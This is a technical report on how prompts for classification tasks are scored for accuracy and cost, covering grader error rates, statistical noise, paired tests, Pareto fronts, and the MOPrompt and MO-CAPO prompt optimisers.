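# Measuring the accuracy and cost of prompts with a separate evaluator model: sources of error in classification benchmarks

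## How a prompt is given an accuracy score and a cost

A prompt is the text that a person or a program sends to a language model to set it a task. In classification, the model reads an item, such as a film review or a support ticket, and returns one label from a fixed list. The wording of the prompt affects how often the model picks the right label and how much text it has to process, and providers charge by the amount of text. Developers therefore compare prompts by accuracy, the share of test items that the model classifies correctly, and by cost per item, measured in money or in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A program almost always measures the accuracy, by running each prompt over a few hundred or a few thousand items. Other language models often write the prompts, mark the answers, or do both.

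### One review, from instruction to mark

Anthropic's developer guide *Define success criteria and build evaluations* includes a small dataset of posts that people have labeled by sentiment. One post, "The movie's plot was terrible, but the acting was phenomenal," is labeled "mixed". The label that a dataset treats as correct is called the reference label.

Suppose that one language model, the prompt generator, has written the instruction "Classify this review as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and output only the label." A program puts the review after the instruction and sends both to a second model, the task model. The task model returns a string of text, which might be "Mixed", "mixed." or "Mixed: weak plot, strong acting". The program reduces the string to a label, a step called parsing, and compares it with the reference label. Anthropic's sample code trims the spaces at both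 ends, converts the string to lower case and tests whether the result equals the reference label. If the reference label is "mixed", the output "Mixed" scores 1, but "Mixed." scores 0 because the code leaves the full stop in place, even though a human reader would accept it. The program scores every item this way, and the average score is the prompt's measured accuracy.

The cost comes out of the same run. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, define the cost of a prompt p on an item x as

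c(p, x) = w_in × (input tokens) + w_out × (output tokens)

and average it over the items. The two weights are prices. Output is dearer because a model processes its input in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. In the prices that Büssing and colleagues collected, the open-weight model Mistral-3.2-24B costs $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens; for GPT-5.2 Pro the figures are $21 and $168. Some experimenters count only the tokens of the prompt itself, which leaves out both the review and the answer.

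### Which model is the "evaluator"

In this literature, "evaluator model" can mean either the model that performs the task or a model that grades the answers. The two are easy to confuse because the accuracy figure can come from either. In *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025), a search for short prompts for classifying film reviews, the evaluator classifies the reviews and a "generator" writes the prompts. In AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*, part of the documentation for Amazon Bedrock, the evaluator reads and scores another model's answers, and "generator" means the model being tested. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), a study of optimisers that run for only a few steps, has the clearest names for these roles.

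| Role | Câmara and colleagues | Büssing and colleagues | *Lineage Is Memory* | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the prompts | generator | meta-LLM | proposer | the user |
| Answers the items | evaluator | evaluation-LLM | task model | generator |
| Marks the answers | comparison with labels | scoring function | evaluator | evaluator |

A claim that somebody "evaluated the prompts with a stronger model" is therefore ambiguous. If the stronger model answered the items, the accuracies are that model's and may not carry over to a cheaper one. If it marked the answers, its marking errors affect the accuracies. One model can also have two roles. In each of their experiments, Büssing and colleagues used the same model to rewrite the prompts and to answer the items. The two roles don't necessarily share information, though. In *Lineage Is Memory* the task model receives only the prompt, so anything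 the proposer has learned from earlier failures, such as the exact spelling of the labels, has to be written into the prompt.

### Three ways to mark an answer

The string comparison above checks for an exact match with a reference label. It needs labels but no additional model, costs almost nothing, and always gives the same answer the same mark. Anthropic ranks grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method and recommends exact match for categorical answers such as sentiment. Classification often needs no grader because the acceptable answers are few enough to list. Developers can sometimes design other tasks so that exact match works. In an example from its cookbook of sample programs, Anthropic has Claude work out how many legs something has and output only the number, so a string comparison is enough.

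A grader that sees the reference label can accept more wordings of a correct answer. In Anthropic's sample code, the grader receives the answer and the reference answer and has to reply "correct" or "incorrect" inside a tag. Such a grader would presumably pass "Mixed: weak plot, strong acting", and perhaps also "good and bad in equal measure". But the program then has to parse the grader's reply as well, and Anthropic's code marks the task model's answer as a fail whenever that reply lacks the tagged word "correct", even if the reply is only malformed.

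A grader without the reference label has to classify the review again, checking whether it is mixed, with one proposed answer already in its input. On reviews it would have misclassified, it will probably fail some right answers and pass some wrong ones. Anthropic's examples of grading without a reference label are tasks with no single right string, such as rating the empathy of a customer-service reply from 1 to 5. Comments in the code recommend grading with a different model from the one that wrote the answer, but the code itself uses the same model for both.

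Classification experiments use a grader in three situations. The task model may answer in free text that a parser cannot reliably reduce to a label, as happens when it is told to reason first. The explanation may count as part of the answer. Finally, the items may have no labels. Büssing and colleagues allow for exact match where labels exist and a grader or other numerical reward where they do not. Graders also supply the score that automatic prompt searches try to raise. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) describes GEPA, an optimiser in the DSPy programming framework, as working this way. But a grader's score can vary from call to call. Lail's graders scored the same response differently on a scale of 1 to 10, and Lail averaged up to eight calls to reduce the noise.

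### True accuracy and the grader's error rates

Measured accuracy is the share of test answers that the scoring procedure passes. True accuracy is the share of items, over the whole population of interest, that the task model classifies correctly under the prompt. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, connect the two through a pair of probabilities. Sensitivity is the probability that the grader passes a correct answer. Specificity is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. Estimating them takes a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Here is an invented one with 200 answers:

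| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Answer incorrect | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The grader's sensitivity is 152/160, or 0.95, and its specificity is 30/40, or 0.75, so it passes a quarter of the wrong answers. Its overall pass rate of 81% is close to the 80% of answers that people found correct only because its ten false passes and eight false fails nearly cancel. They would not do so for a prompt with a different share of wrong answers.

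Youden's J combines the two rates into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.70 here. According to Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, J ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. They prefer it to plain agreement with human labels because agreement depends on how common each kind of answer is. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Grader A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 of the rest, while grader B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B agrees with the labels more often, 90% against 85%, because most responses broke no rule, but A separates the two kinds better, with a J of 0.61 against 0.49. When two prompts are compared and the grader's error rates are the same for both, the expected gap between their scores is the true gap times J.

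Exact match has a sensitivity and a specificity too. Each "Mixed." that earns a 0 lowers the sensitivity.

### How far chance moves a score

Even a perfect marker leaves the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger population of items that the test might have contained. For an accuracy a on n items, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates, is

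√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 90% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. With 1,000 items, it extends about 2 points. The formula holds for independent items, but several reviews of the same film are not independent. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

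The score also varies by chance because the task model may label the same review differently on a second run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of items and a part from the model's varying answers. Averaging several answers per item reduces only the second part. In an example of Miller's, with item difficulty spread evenly, four answers per item halve the total variance, and no number of answers removes more than two thirds of it. In a similar example of Miller's, lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) to zero triples the variance between items and leaves the total variance for a single answer per item unchanged.

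Comparing two prompts is easier than measuring either one, provided that both run on the same items. An item on which both prompts earn a 1 adds the same amount to both scores, an item on which both earn a 0 adds nothing to either, and in the difference they drop out. What remains are the items on which the marks disagree. Call an item a fix if only the new prompt gets it right and a break if only the old one does. Then

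difference in accuracy = (fixes − breaks)/n.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 items, 8 fixes and 1 break, a gain of 35 points. McNemar's exact test is a way to judge whether chance could explain that gain. It leaves out the 11 items on which the methods agree and calculates the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, which is about 4%. The result of a real comparison can also depend on very few items. *FutureBench* (2026) compared prompts by how often a model adopted a false answer. For the model DeepSeek-V3, one change of prompt moved 22 of 902 items in one direction and 5 in the other. The rate rose by 1.9 points (p = 0.002), and the other 875 items did not contribute to that difference.

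The same arithmetic limits what a small test can detect. A new prompt that fixes three items in 100 and breaks none gains three points, but three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Six fixes and no breaks are needed to get below the customary 5% threshold. On 100 items, then, a gap smaller than six points cannot pass the test, and most six-point gaps will fail too, because a real change of wording usually breaks some items.

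Pairing still reduces the number of items needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test needed, at the median, fewer than half as many items as the formula for separate samples. Even so, a tester needs about 1,030 shared items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 65% and 60% when the correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.3. Some disagreements will also not be caused by the new wording, because even the same prompt will give different results on some items when it is run twice.

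### Setting accuracy against cost

Take three invented prompts for reviews that average 250 tokens, at the Mistral prices above.

| Prompt | Instruction | Answer | Cost per million reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, label only | 15 tokens | 2 tokens | $22 | 90% |
| B: reasons first, then the label | 25 tokens | 120 tokens | $60 | 93% |
| C: long definitions, label only | 120 tokens | 2 tokens | $30 | 89% |

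One prompt Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and accuracy and strictly better on at least one of them. A dominates C because it is cheaper and more accurate. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B is three points more accurate but costs $38 more. The Pareto front is the set of prompts that no other prompt dominates, here A and B. The table also shows that the ranking by cost depends on how cost is measured. B has a much shorter instruction than C but costs twice as much in dollars.

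A weighted objective combines accuracy and cost into one score: accuracy − λ × cost. With accuracy in points and cost in dollars, A scores 90 − 22λ and B scores 93 − 60λ, so B scores higher if λ is below 3/38, or about 0.08 points per dollar. Users have to choose λ before seeing which prompts are available. Büssing and colleagues consider that choice hard, and their optimiser returns an approximation of the whole front instead. A weighted objective can also miss a prompt that some users would want. If C scored 91% at $50, it would belong to the front, but no value of λ would select it.

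### The loop of a prompt optimiser

A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes prompts, scores them and keeps the best. The optimiser that *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes scores a starting prompt on a training set, then gives the prompt generator that prompt and the items that prompt got wrong, and collects revised prompts. It scores the revisions on a validation set, keeps the best, and repeats the process at most three times. Other optimisers generate candidates differently. The one in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) builds up a pool of prompts before using its budget to score them, but, as is usual, it returns the prompt with the highest measured score.

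The selection set is the set of items the program uses to score and choose prompts. Held-out items are not used to write or choose prompts. Büssing and colleagues, for example, optimised on 300 items and tested the results on 500 others.

### Where error enters

Each step between the review and the final choice of a prompt can add an error of its own:

1. Reference labels. One person may call the film review "mixed" and another "negative", but the dataset accepts a single answer.
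2. Parsing. A full stop or a polite opening phrase can turn a right answer into a 0, and some prompts provoke such extras more than others do.
3. Run-to-run variation. The task model may answer differently next time, and so may the grader.
4. The grader. It passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones, perhaps at different rates for different prompts.
5. The sample of items. A few hundred reviews stand in for all the reviews that the prompt will ever meet.
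6. The cost measure. A count of the instruction's tokens misses long answers, and prices differ between models.
7. The choice of the best. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck, so the winner's score on the selection set tends to overstate its true accuracy.

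## Two published cost-accuracy experiments and what they measured

Câmara and colleagues built MOPrompt to find instructions that are as accurate as those from an ordinary search but shorter. Their experiment is small enough to rework by hand, and it contains several of the errors listed above. Büssing and colleagues designed MO-CAPO for the same purpose, but they measured cost in money and tested the chosen prompts on new items.

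### How MOPrompt selects prompts

Câmara and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write ten instructions for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Over ten generations, it combined pairs of existing instructions (crossover) and reworded the results (mutation). A task model then classified 100 reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, from a Portuguese translation of the IMDb dataset. The researchers tested two task models, Google's small Gemma-2B and Sabiazinho-3, which Maritaca AI trained for Brazilian Portuguese. They ran each model zero-shot, with the instruction alone, and few-shot, with worked examples added.

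An algorithm called NSGA-II decides which prompts survive. It works in three steps:

1. Put the current prompts and their offspring into one pool.
2. Sort the pool into fronts. The first is the Pareto front. Set its prompts aside, and the Pareto front of the rest is the second, and so on.
3. Fill the next generation front by front. If a front has more prompts than there are places left, keep the ones that lie furthest from their neighbours.

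This example applies the procedure to six prompts, only three of which can be kept. P, R and S have the scores of real prompts from the experiment, and the other three are invented.

| Prompt | Tokens | Accuracy | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 79% | 1 | end of front |
| Q | 11 | 80% | 1 | 0.97 |
| R | 12 | 85% | 1 | 1.76 |
| S | 19 | 87% | 1 | end of front |
| T | 13 | 84% | 2 | |
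| U | 20 | 82% | 3 | |

NSGA-II has to select three of the four prompts. It keeps the two at the ends, P and S, and chooses between Q and R by crowding distance. To calculate this for a prompt, it takes the gap between the prompt's two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective, and adds the results. Q's neighbours, P and R, are 2 tokens apart in a range of 9 and 6 points apart in a range of 8, so Q's crowding distance is 2/9 + 6/8 = 0.97. R's is 1.76, so NSGA-II keeps R and drops Q. This tie-break spreads the selected prompts along the front, so that users have distinct trade-offs to choose from.

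These steps don't account for chance. T falls to the second front because R is one token shorter and got one more review right.

For comparison, Câmara and colleagues reimplemented EvoPrompt, an earlier method that optimises only for accuracy. Their version sends the same requests to GPT-4o mini, including the request for short and direct prompts, but picks parents with probability proportional to their accuracy. This selection is weak because a prompt with 87% accuracy is only about 10% more likely to become a parent than one with 79%.

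### What 100 reviews can support

| Task model | Shortest prompt on the front | Most accurate prompt on the front | Best prompt of the accuracy-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, few-shot | 76%, 10 tokens | 81%, 13 tokens | 82%, 20 tokens |
| Gemma-2B, zero-shot | 79%, 10 tokens | 85%, 12 tokens | 87%, 19 tokens |
| Sabiazinho-3, few-shot | 96%, 10 tokens | 97%, 11 tokens | 97%, 16 tokens |
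| Sabiazinho-3, zero-shot | 95%, 10 tokens | 96%, 11 tokens | 96%, 18 tokens |

Câmara and colleagues conclude that MOPrompt consistently finds better prompts than the accuracy-only search. Its prompts dominate on Sabiazinho-3, where they have the same accuracy with fewer tokens, but not on Gemma-2B, where the accuracy-only search's longer prompts scored higher. The 19-token prompt belongs on Gemma's zero-shot Pareto front by definition, but MOPrompt did not find it.

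Câmara and colleagues treat a 12-token prompt that scored 85% as comparable to a 19-token prompt that scored 87%. The standard error of the higher score is 3.4 points, and the gap is two reviews, whereas a paired test on 100 items needs a gap of six to detect a difference. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer the longer prompt, but they don't establish that the two are equally good. If the prompts disagreed on ten reviews, with the longer one right on six and the shorter one right on four, the 95% interval would run from the shorter prompt being about 8 points worse to its being 4 points better.

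The 97% scores are only slightly less uncertain. Each prompt misclassified three reviews, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 91% to 99%, and some of those errors may come from wrong labels in the dataset. The two prompts on Sabiazinho-3's few-shot front differ by one token and one correctly classified review.

All the accuracies in the table are probably too high, because the search chose its prompts by their scores on the same 100 reviews that Câmara and colleagues call a test set. If each generation adds ten prompts, a run scores about 110 prompts on those reviews and reports the best. The table gives one value per setting and doesn't show the spread across repeated runs.

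In the table, Gemma-2B's few-shot scores are 3 to 5 points lower than its zero-shot scores, and Sabiazinho-3's are at most a point higher. Câmara and colleagues nevertheless conclude that examples typically improve performance, and that Gemma-2B depends on them more than Sabiazinho-3 does. Only the difference between the task models, whose best prompts average 84% and 96.5%, is clearly too large to be due to chance.

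### What the token count leaves out

Câmara and colleagues define cost as the number of tokens in the prompt. They count tokens with a tool that splits text into words and punctuation marks, so the count doesn't depend on any one model's tokenizer. Each of the twelve counts equals the number of tokens in the instruction sentence, plus two for the quotation marks around it. The counts don't include the review or the examples in the few-shot prompts, which also have counts of 10 to 20, too few to include even one example.

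The 31% saving on Sabiazinho-3 therefore comes down to three words and the quotation marks around the two labels. IMDb reviews average more than 200 words. With 250 tokens for a review, as in the cost example above, the savings shrink:

| What the count includes | Gemma-2B, zero-shot | Sabiazinho-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 19 → 12 tokens (37%) | 16 → 11 tokens (31%) |
| Instruction and review | 269 → 262 tokens (2.6%) | 266 → 261 tokens (1.9%) |
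| Instruction, review and two reviews as examples | | 766 → 761 tokens (0.7%) |

Leaving the review out of the cost comparison can be justified because it adds the same amount to every prompt and so cannot change which is cheaper. But including it makes the difference between prompts a smaller share of the total cost. At the price of Mistral-3.2-24B, seven input tokens per review cost 56 cents per million reviews. If the two-point gap in accuracy were real, the shorter prompt would save that 56 cents but misclassify 20,000 more reviews.

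The examples are harder to excuse, because prompts can differ in how many they have. The answers can differ in length too.

### How MO-CAPO races its candidates

Büssing and colleagues included all of the task model's input and output in the cost. They ran their search on four tasks: sorting news articles by topic (AG News), telling subjective from objective sentences about films (Subj), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python programs (MBPP). The task models were GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-3.2-24B and Qwen3-30B. Each combination was run three times, with a budget of 7.5 million task-model tokens per run.

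Scoring every candidate on all 300 development items would use up that budget quickly. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of MO-CAPO, avoids this by dividing the items into blocks and racing the prompts against each other. After each block, the program drops any prompt that enough rivals have beaten in a statistical test, and the rest go on to the next block. Büssing and colleagues ran CAPO with blocks of 30 items and a loose significance threshold of 0.2. Zehle and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, because a correction would keep weak prompts in the race longer.

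Because two objectives don't give a single ranking, MO-CAPO keeps a set of incumbents, the prompts that currently form its front. It tests each new prompt, the challenger, on one block and compares it, on the same items, with the incumbent closest to it in cost and accuracy. If that incumbent dominates the challenger, MO-CAPO stops testing the challenger but can still use it as a parent. Otherwise, it tests the challenger on more blocks. A challenger that passes all the blocks the incumbents have in common becomes an incumbent unless one of them dominates it. MO-CAPO then removes any incumbents that the new one dominates. Comparing the challenger with only the closest incumbent reduces the risk of rejecting a good prompt after an unlucky block.

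MO-CAPO scored the average prompt on about 90 items instead of 300. In one setting, it therefore evaluated 5.7 times as many prompts within the same budget as a version of NSGA-II that scored every prompt in full.

### Measuring a front that may not hold up

Prompts that form a front on the development items may not form one on new items. Take three invented prompts, with costs in dollars per million items:

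| Prompt | Cost | Accuracy, development | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 80% | 80% |
| B | $40 | 85% | 78% |
| C | $60 | 90% | 88% |

On the held-out items, A dominates B. Hypervolume, a common measure of a front, is the share of the cost-accuracy plane, up to a fixed worst point, that at least one of the front's prompts dominates. With a worst point of $100 and 50% accuracy, A and C cover 54% of that area. Including B doesn't change this figure, so hypervolume doesn't reflect the possibility that a user might have picked B.

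The approximation gap shows this risk as the difference between two hypervolumes on the held-out items. The optimistic hypervolume uses only the prompts that no other prompt dominates (A and C). The pessimistic one uses only the prompts that dominate no other prompt (B and C), and comes to 42%. The gap is 13 percentage points before rounding. It would be zero if none of the prompts dominated another on these items.

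The noisy R2 metric models the user's choice more directly. Büssing and colleagues drew 500 sets of preferences between cost and accuracy. For each set, they picked the prompt that looked best on the development items and then scored it on the held-out items. A user whose preferences led to B would expect 85% accuracy and get 78%, and the metric uses the 78%. A prompt's score was its weighted shortfall from the ideal on either cost or accuracy, whichever was larger. This rule can select prompts on the front that no weighted sum would pick. The metric is the average score over all the sets, so lower is better.

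### Where MO-CAPO won and where it did not

MO-CAPO had the best noisy R2 in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and model. NSGA-II was best in three: AG News with Qwen3-30B, and MBPP with Mistral-3.2-24B and with Qwen3-30B. On AG News with Mistral-3.2-24B, the starting instructions beat both optimisers.

Büssing and colleagues note that MO-CAPO's three losses to NSGA-II lie within one standard deviation. So do at least four of its eight wins, including all three on Subj, where the closest result was 0.129 against 0.130. Under a stricter test, a method wins only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. MO-CAPO won this way in 5 of the 12 combinations and NSGA-II in one. Büssing and colleagues wrote this version of NSGA-II for the comparison, with few-shot examples and CAPO's crossover and mutation, so the result doesn't measure MOPrompt itself.

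On the two classification tasks, the most accurate prompts had these average accuracies on 500 held-out items:

| Task and model | Starting instructions | NSGA-II | MO-CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj, GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Subj, Mistral-3.2-24B | 67.3% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Subj, Qwen3-30B | 75.4% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| AG News, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| AG News, Mistral-3.2-24B | 85.9% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
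| AG News, Qwen3-30B | 85.0% | 89.3% | 88.5% |

A score on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so MO-CAPO and NSGA-II are hard to tell apart by score. The gains on Subj, 13 to 25 points, are much too large to be explained by sampling error. On AG News, only Qwen3-30B gained more than about a point. Much of MO-CAPO's advantage is speed. It often needed less than a third of the budget to reach 80% of its final hypervolume, while NSGA-II usually needed much more.

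On one Subj front for Mistral-3.2-24B, a single sentence without examples reached 64.0% accuracy for $9.35 per million items. A prompt with one example reached 76.2% for $14.35, and one with three examples reached 89.0% for $26.62. The answers cost about $4 in each case, so most of the extra cost comes from examples and longer instructions. MOPrompt's count excludes the examples.

On MBPP, one of Qwen3-30B's prompts cost more in total than a longer one because it led to longer answers. Its input cost was $15.52, against $23.99 for the longer prompt, but its total cost was $52.65, against $46.63. The longer prompt was also more accurate. A search that counted only input cost would have rated the shorter prompt as cheaper. Still, an optimiser controls the input more easily than the output. When Büssing and colleagues set the input price to zero, the input more than doubled on GSM8K and more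 than tripled on Subj. Setting the output price to zero lengthened the answers by about 1% on GSM8K and 40% on Subj.

### A fixed exchange rate between tokens and accuracy

MO-CAPO lets users choose how much accuracy to give up for a lower cost, whereas other optimisers fix this trade-off in advance. CAPO's usual setting deducts 5 points from the score of a prompt as long as the longest starting prompt, so the penalty for a given length depends on how long the starting prompts are.

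*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the whole harness, the Python code that builds the prompt, calls the model and parses the answer. The system maximises accuracy plus a safety score minus a token penalty, which is 1 point of accuracy per 1,000 tokens. At this rate, the seven tokens that MOPrompt saved on Gemma-2B would be worth 0.007 points, so the 19-token prompt would score clearly higher unless its two-point accuracy lead was due to chance.

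The rate differs between parts of the code. Mukherjee and Tanjim's appendix also gives settings for another part, where 1,000 tokens are equivalent to 10 points. The price of a token also varies by model. Over a million items, 1,000 extra input tokens per item cost $80 on Mistral-3.2-24B and $21,000 on GPT-5.2 Pro, and output tokens cost several times more.

For their results tables, Mukherjee and Tanjim replace the search score with a reporting score, accuracy times safety divided by the logarithm of the token count. The two scores imply very different trade-offs. If a harness uses 500 tokens and is 80% accurate, an equally safe rival using 2,000 tokens needs 81.5% accuracy to match it under the search score, but about 98% under the reporting score. Both scores favour accurate, safe harnesses that use few tokens, as Mukherjee and Tanjim argue, but they can rank two harnesses differently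 when one uses fewer tokens and the other is more accurate. The published values must also involve some rescaling, because a perfect harness at 672 tokens would score 0.15 by the printed formula, while MoMHa, which averages 672 tokens on the capability tasks, has a mean score of 0.48 over all ten tasks. When Mukherjee and Tanjim checked the ranking under several other scoring rules, MoMHa always stayed first on the synthetic tasks and in the top three on public benchmarks.

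### What a full cost contains

A user who runs a prompt pays for the instruction, the examples, the item and the answer. Four other costs are easy to miss.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers usually bill it as output even when they hide it. At the Mistral-3.2-24B prices, 100 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 400 tokens of input, so wording that makes the model reason a little longer can cancel the saving from a shorter instruction. Büssing and colleagues' formula accounts for this cost as long as the output count includes the hidden tokens.

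Many providers cache the opening part of an input and charge less for it when it repeats from call to call. The instruction and examples repeat but the item doesn't, so long prompts with many examples benefit most. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a 2,000-token block of examples costs as much as 200 ordinary tokens. Providers often set a minimum length for caching, and a 12-token instruction would fall well below it. Büssing and colleagues' formula has one input price, so it would overstate the cost of long prompts for a user who gets this discount.

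Many programs repeat a call when the answer doesn't parse. If 5% of calls fail this way, the average item needs about 1.05 calls, which adds about 5% to the bill. That is nearly twice the 2.6% that MOPrompt's shorter instruction saves.

Zehle and colleagues estimate that one EvoPrompt search with its original settings takes 4 to 6 million input tokens and 2 to 3 million output tokens, which would cost about $34 on GPT-4.1 or $300 on Claude Opus 4 at March 2025 prices. At that GPT-4.1 price, removing seven tokens from an instruction saves $14 per million reviews, so the savings would cover the $34 search after about 2.4 million reviews. The MO-CAPO budget of 7.5 million tokens includes only the task model's tokens, not those used to write new prompts.

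A grader would add to the cost of the search. MOPrompt tests about 110 prompts on 100 reviews each, which takes about 11,000 calls to the task model. Exact match scores the answers at no cost, but a grader would need another 11,000 calls, each with the review and the answer in its input. This is a one-off cost, since users of the finished prompt don't pay for grading on every item, so it matters most for small deployments.

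### Whether a prompt keeps its place on another task model

Developers often choose a prompt on one model and run it on another, because the second is cheaper or has replaced the first. The prompt's accuracy doesn't carry over. The instruction "Classifique este sentimento como positivo ou negativo" ("Classify this sentiment as positive or negative") appears on the fronts for both models that Câmara and colleagues tested. It scored 79% on Gemma-2B without examples and 96% on Sabiazinho-3 with them. Such a difference wouldn't affect the choice of prompt if the prompts ranked in the same order on both models.

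The ranking of prompts usually changes from one model to another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects earlier evidence of this, including a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the agreement between models' rankings of prompts was 0.238 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models in a scoring task. For almost all pairs of models, the prompts' results on one model correlated only weakly with their results on the other, and the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested single prompt templates for fine-tuning, with the same template performing best across models on only about 30% of datasets.

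Gains from optimisation carry over to other models better than rankings do, though they usually shrink. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and ran them on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The optimised prompts usually still beat the starting prompts, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models gained 3.5 points on average from prompts made from their own reasoning and 1.3 points from prompts made from other models' reasoning. On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found gains in 31 of 49 transfers between models and losses in 16. Prompts from weaker models can help too, and one raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%.

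*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), the test closest to this report's subject, had a less encouraging result. It moved optimised instructions between models on 400 items of ANLI, a classification task about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. About 90% of the receiving models' answers stayed the same, so a new prompt changed around 38 answers, for a net loss of five or six correct ones. For any single pair of models, a loss that small could be due to chance, but the average shows no benefit.

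These results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve two different comparisons. A prompt optimised on one model often beats a plain starting prompt on another, since some of its content, such as a clearer description of the task, helps any model. But the weak agreement between rankings suggests that it often won't beat the other candidates on the new model. A two-point difference between two finalists on one model is weak evidence of their order on another.

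Very short prompts may also fail on models other than the one they were shortened for. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in few-shot prompts down to the minimum each model needed, then tested the shortened prompts on other models. They usually worked, but one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models. A search that favors short prompts removes text its own task model doesn't need, even though another model may need it.

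The balance between cost and accuracy can also vary between models. Mukherjee and Tanjim developed their harnesses on Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran them unchanged on 12 models, including Haiku. MoMHa had the best combined score on 8 of them. Three of the four exceptions, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length regardless of the harness's instructions, and DSPy's shorter prompts scored best on those three. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute this to the reasoning tokens in the denominator of their score. That can only be part of the explanation, because a large fixed number of reasoning tokens makes differences in prompt length matter less. Extra calls may also contribute, since a model that has to check its own answer goes through its long reasoning twice.

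## Theory: how marking errors change accuracy scores and the ranking of prompts

Câmara and colleagues marked every answer by comparing it with a label, so grader errors did not affect their accuracy scores. When a grader marks the answers, its errors also affect the score. The grader's sensitivity and specificity determine how large that effect is and whether it makes a cheaper prompt look better or worse than it is.

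### The average score under an imperfect grader

A grader passes an answer either because the answer is right and the grader recognises it, or because the answer is wrong and the grader misses the mistake. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected share of passes is

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives the formula that Lee and colleagues start from:

expected measured accuracy = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity).

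Measured accuracy changes linearly with true accuracy, from 1 − specificity for a prompt that gets every answer wrong to the evaluator's sensitivity for a prompt that gets every answer right.

In this example, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so J is 0.75. The example uses a lower specificity because graders often mark wrong answers correct. In *SLMJury* (2026), this mistake made up about 60–65% of the errors of the three best small graders. Prompt A gets 90% of items right, and Prompt B, which is cheaper, gets 86% right.

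- A: 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.20 = 0.875
- B: 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.20 = 0.845

Both scores are too low. Among 1,000 of A's answers, the grader fails 45 of the 900 right ones and passes 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so A gets 25 fewer passes than it should. The same grader would score a weak prompt too high. If a prompt's true accuracy were 60%, the grader would fail 30 of the 600 right answers and pass 80 of the 400 wrong ones, and the prompt would score 65%.

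The bias changes sign at the accuracy where false passes and false fails cancel:

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)].

In this example, that is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Lee and colleagues use a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, which puts the change at 75%. When an optimiser improves a prompt's accuracy from 60% to 90%, the measured gain is therefore too small. With the grader in the example, it is 22.5 points instead of 30.

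### A constant error rate keeps the order but shrinks the gap

If the grader's error rates are the same for every prompt and J is above zero, a prompt with higher true accuracy always has a higher expected score. The grader doesn't affect the prompts' costs. Each prompt therefore dominates the same other prompts whether accuracy is measured by expected score or true accuracy, and the Pareto front contains the same prompts. If J were zero, all prompts would have the same expected score, and if J were negative, their ranking by expected score would be reversed.

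The distances between prompts do change, since each measured gap is J times the true one. A's lead of 4 points becomes 3.

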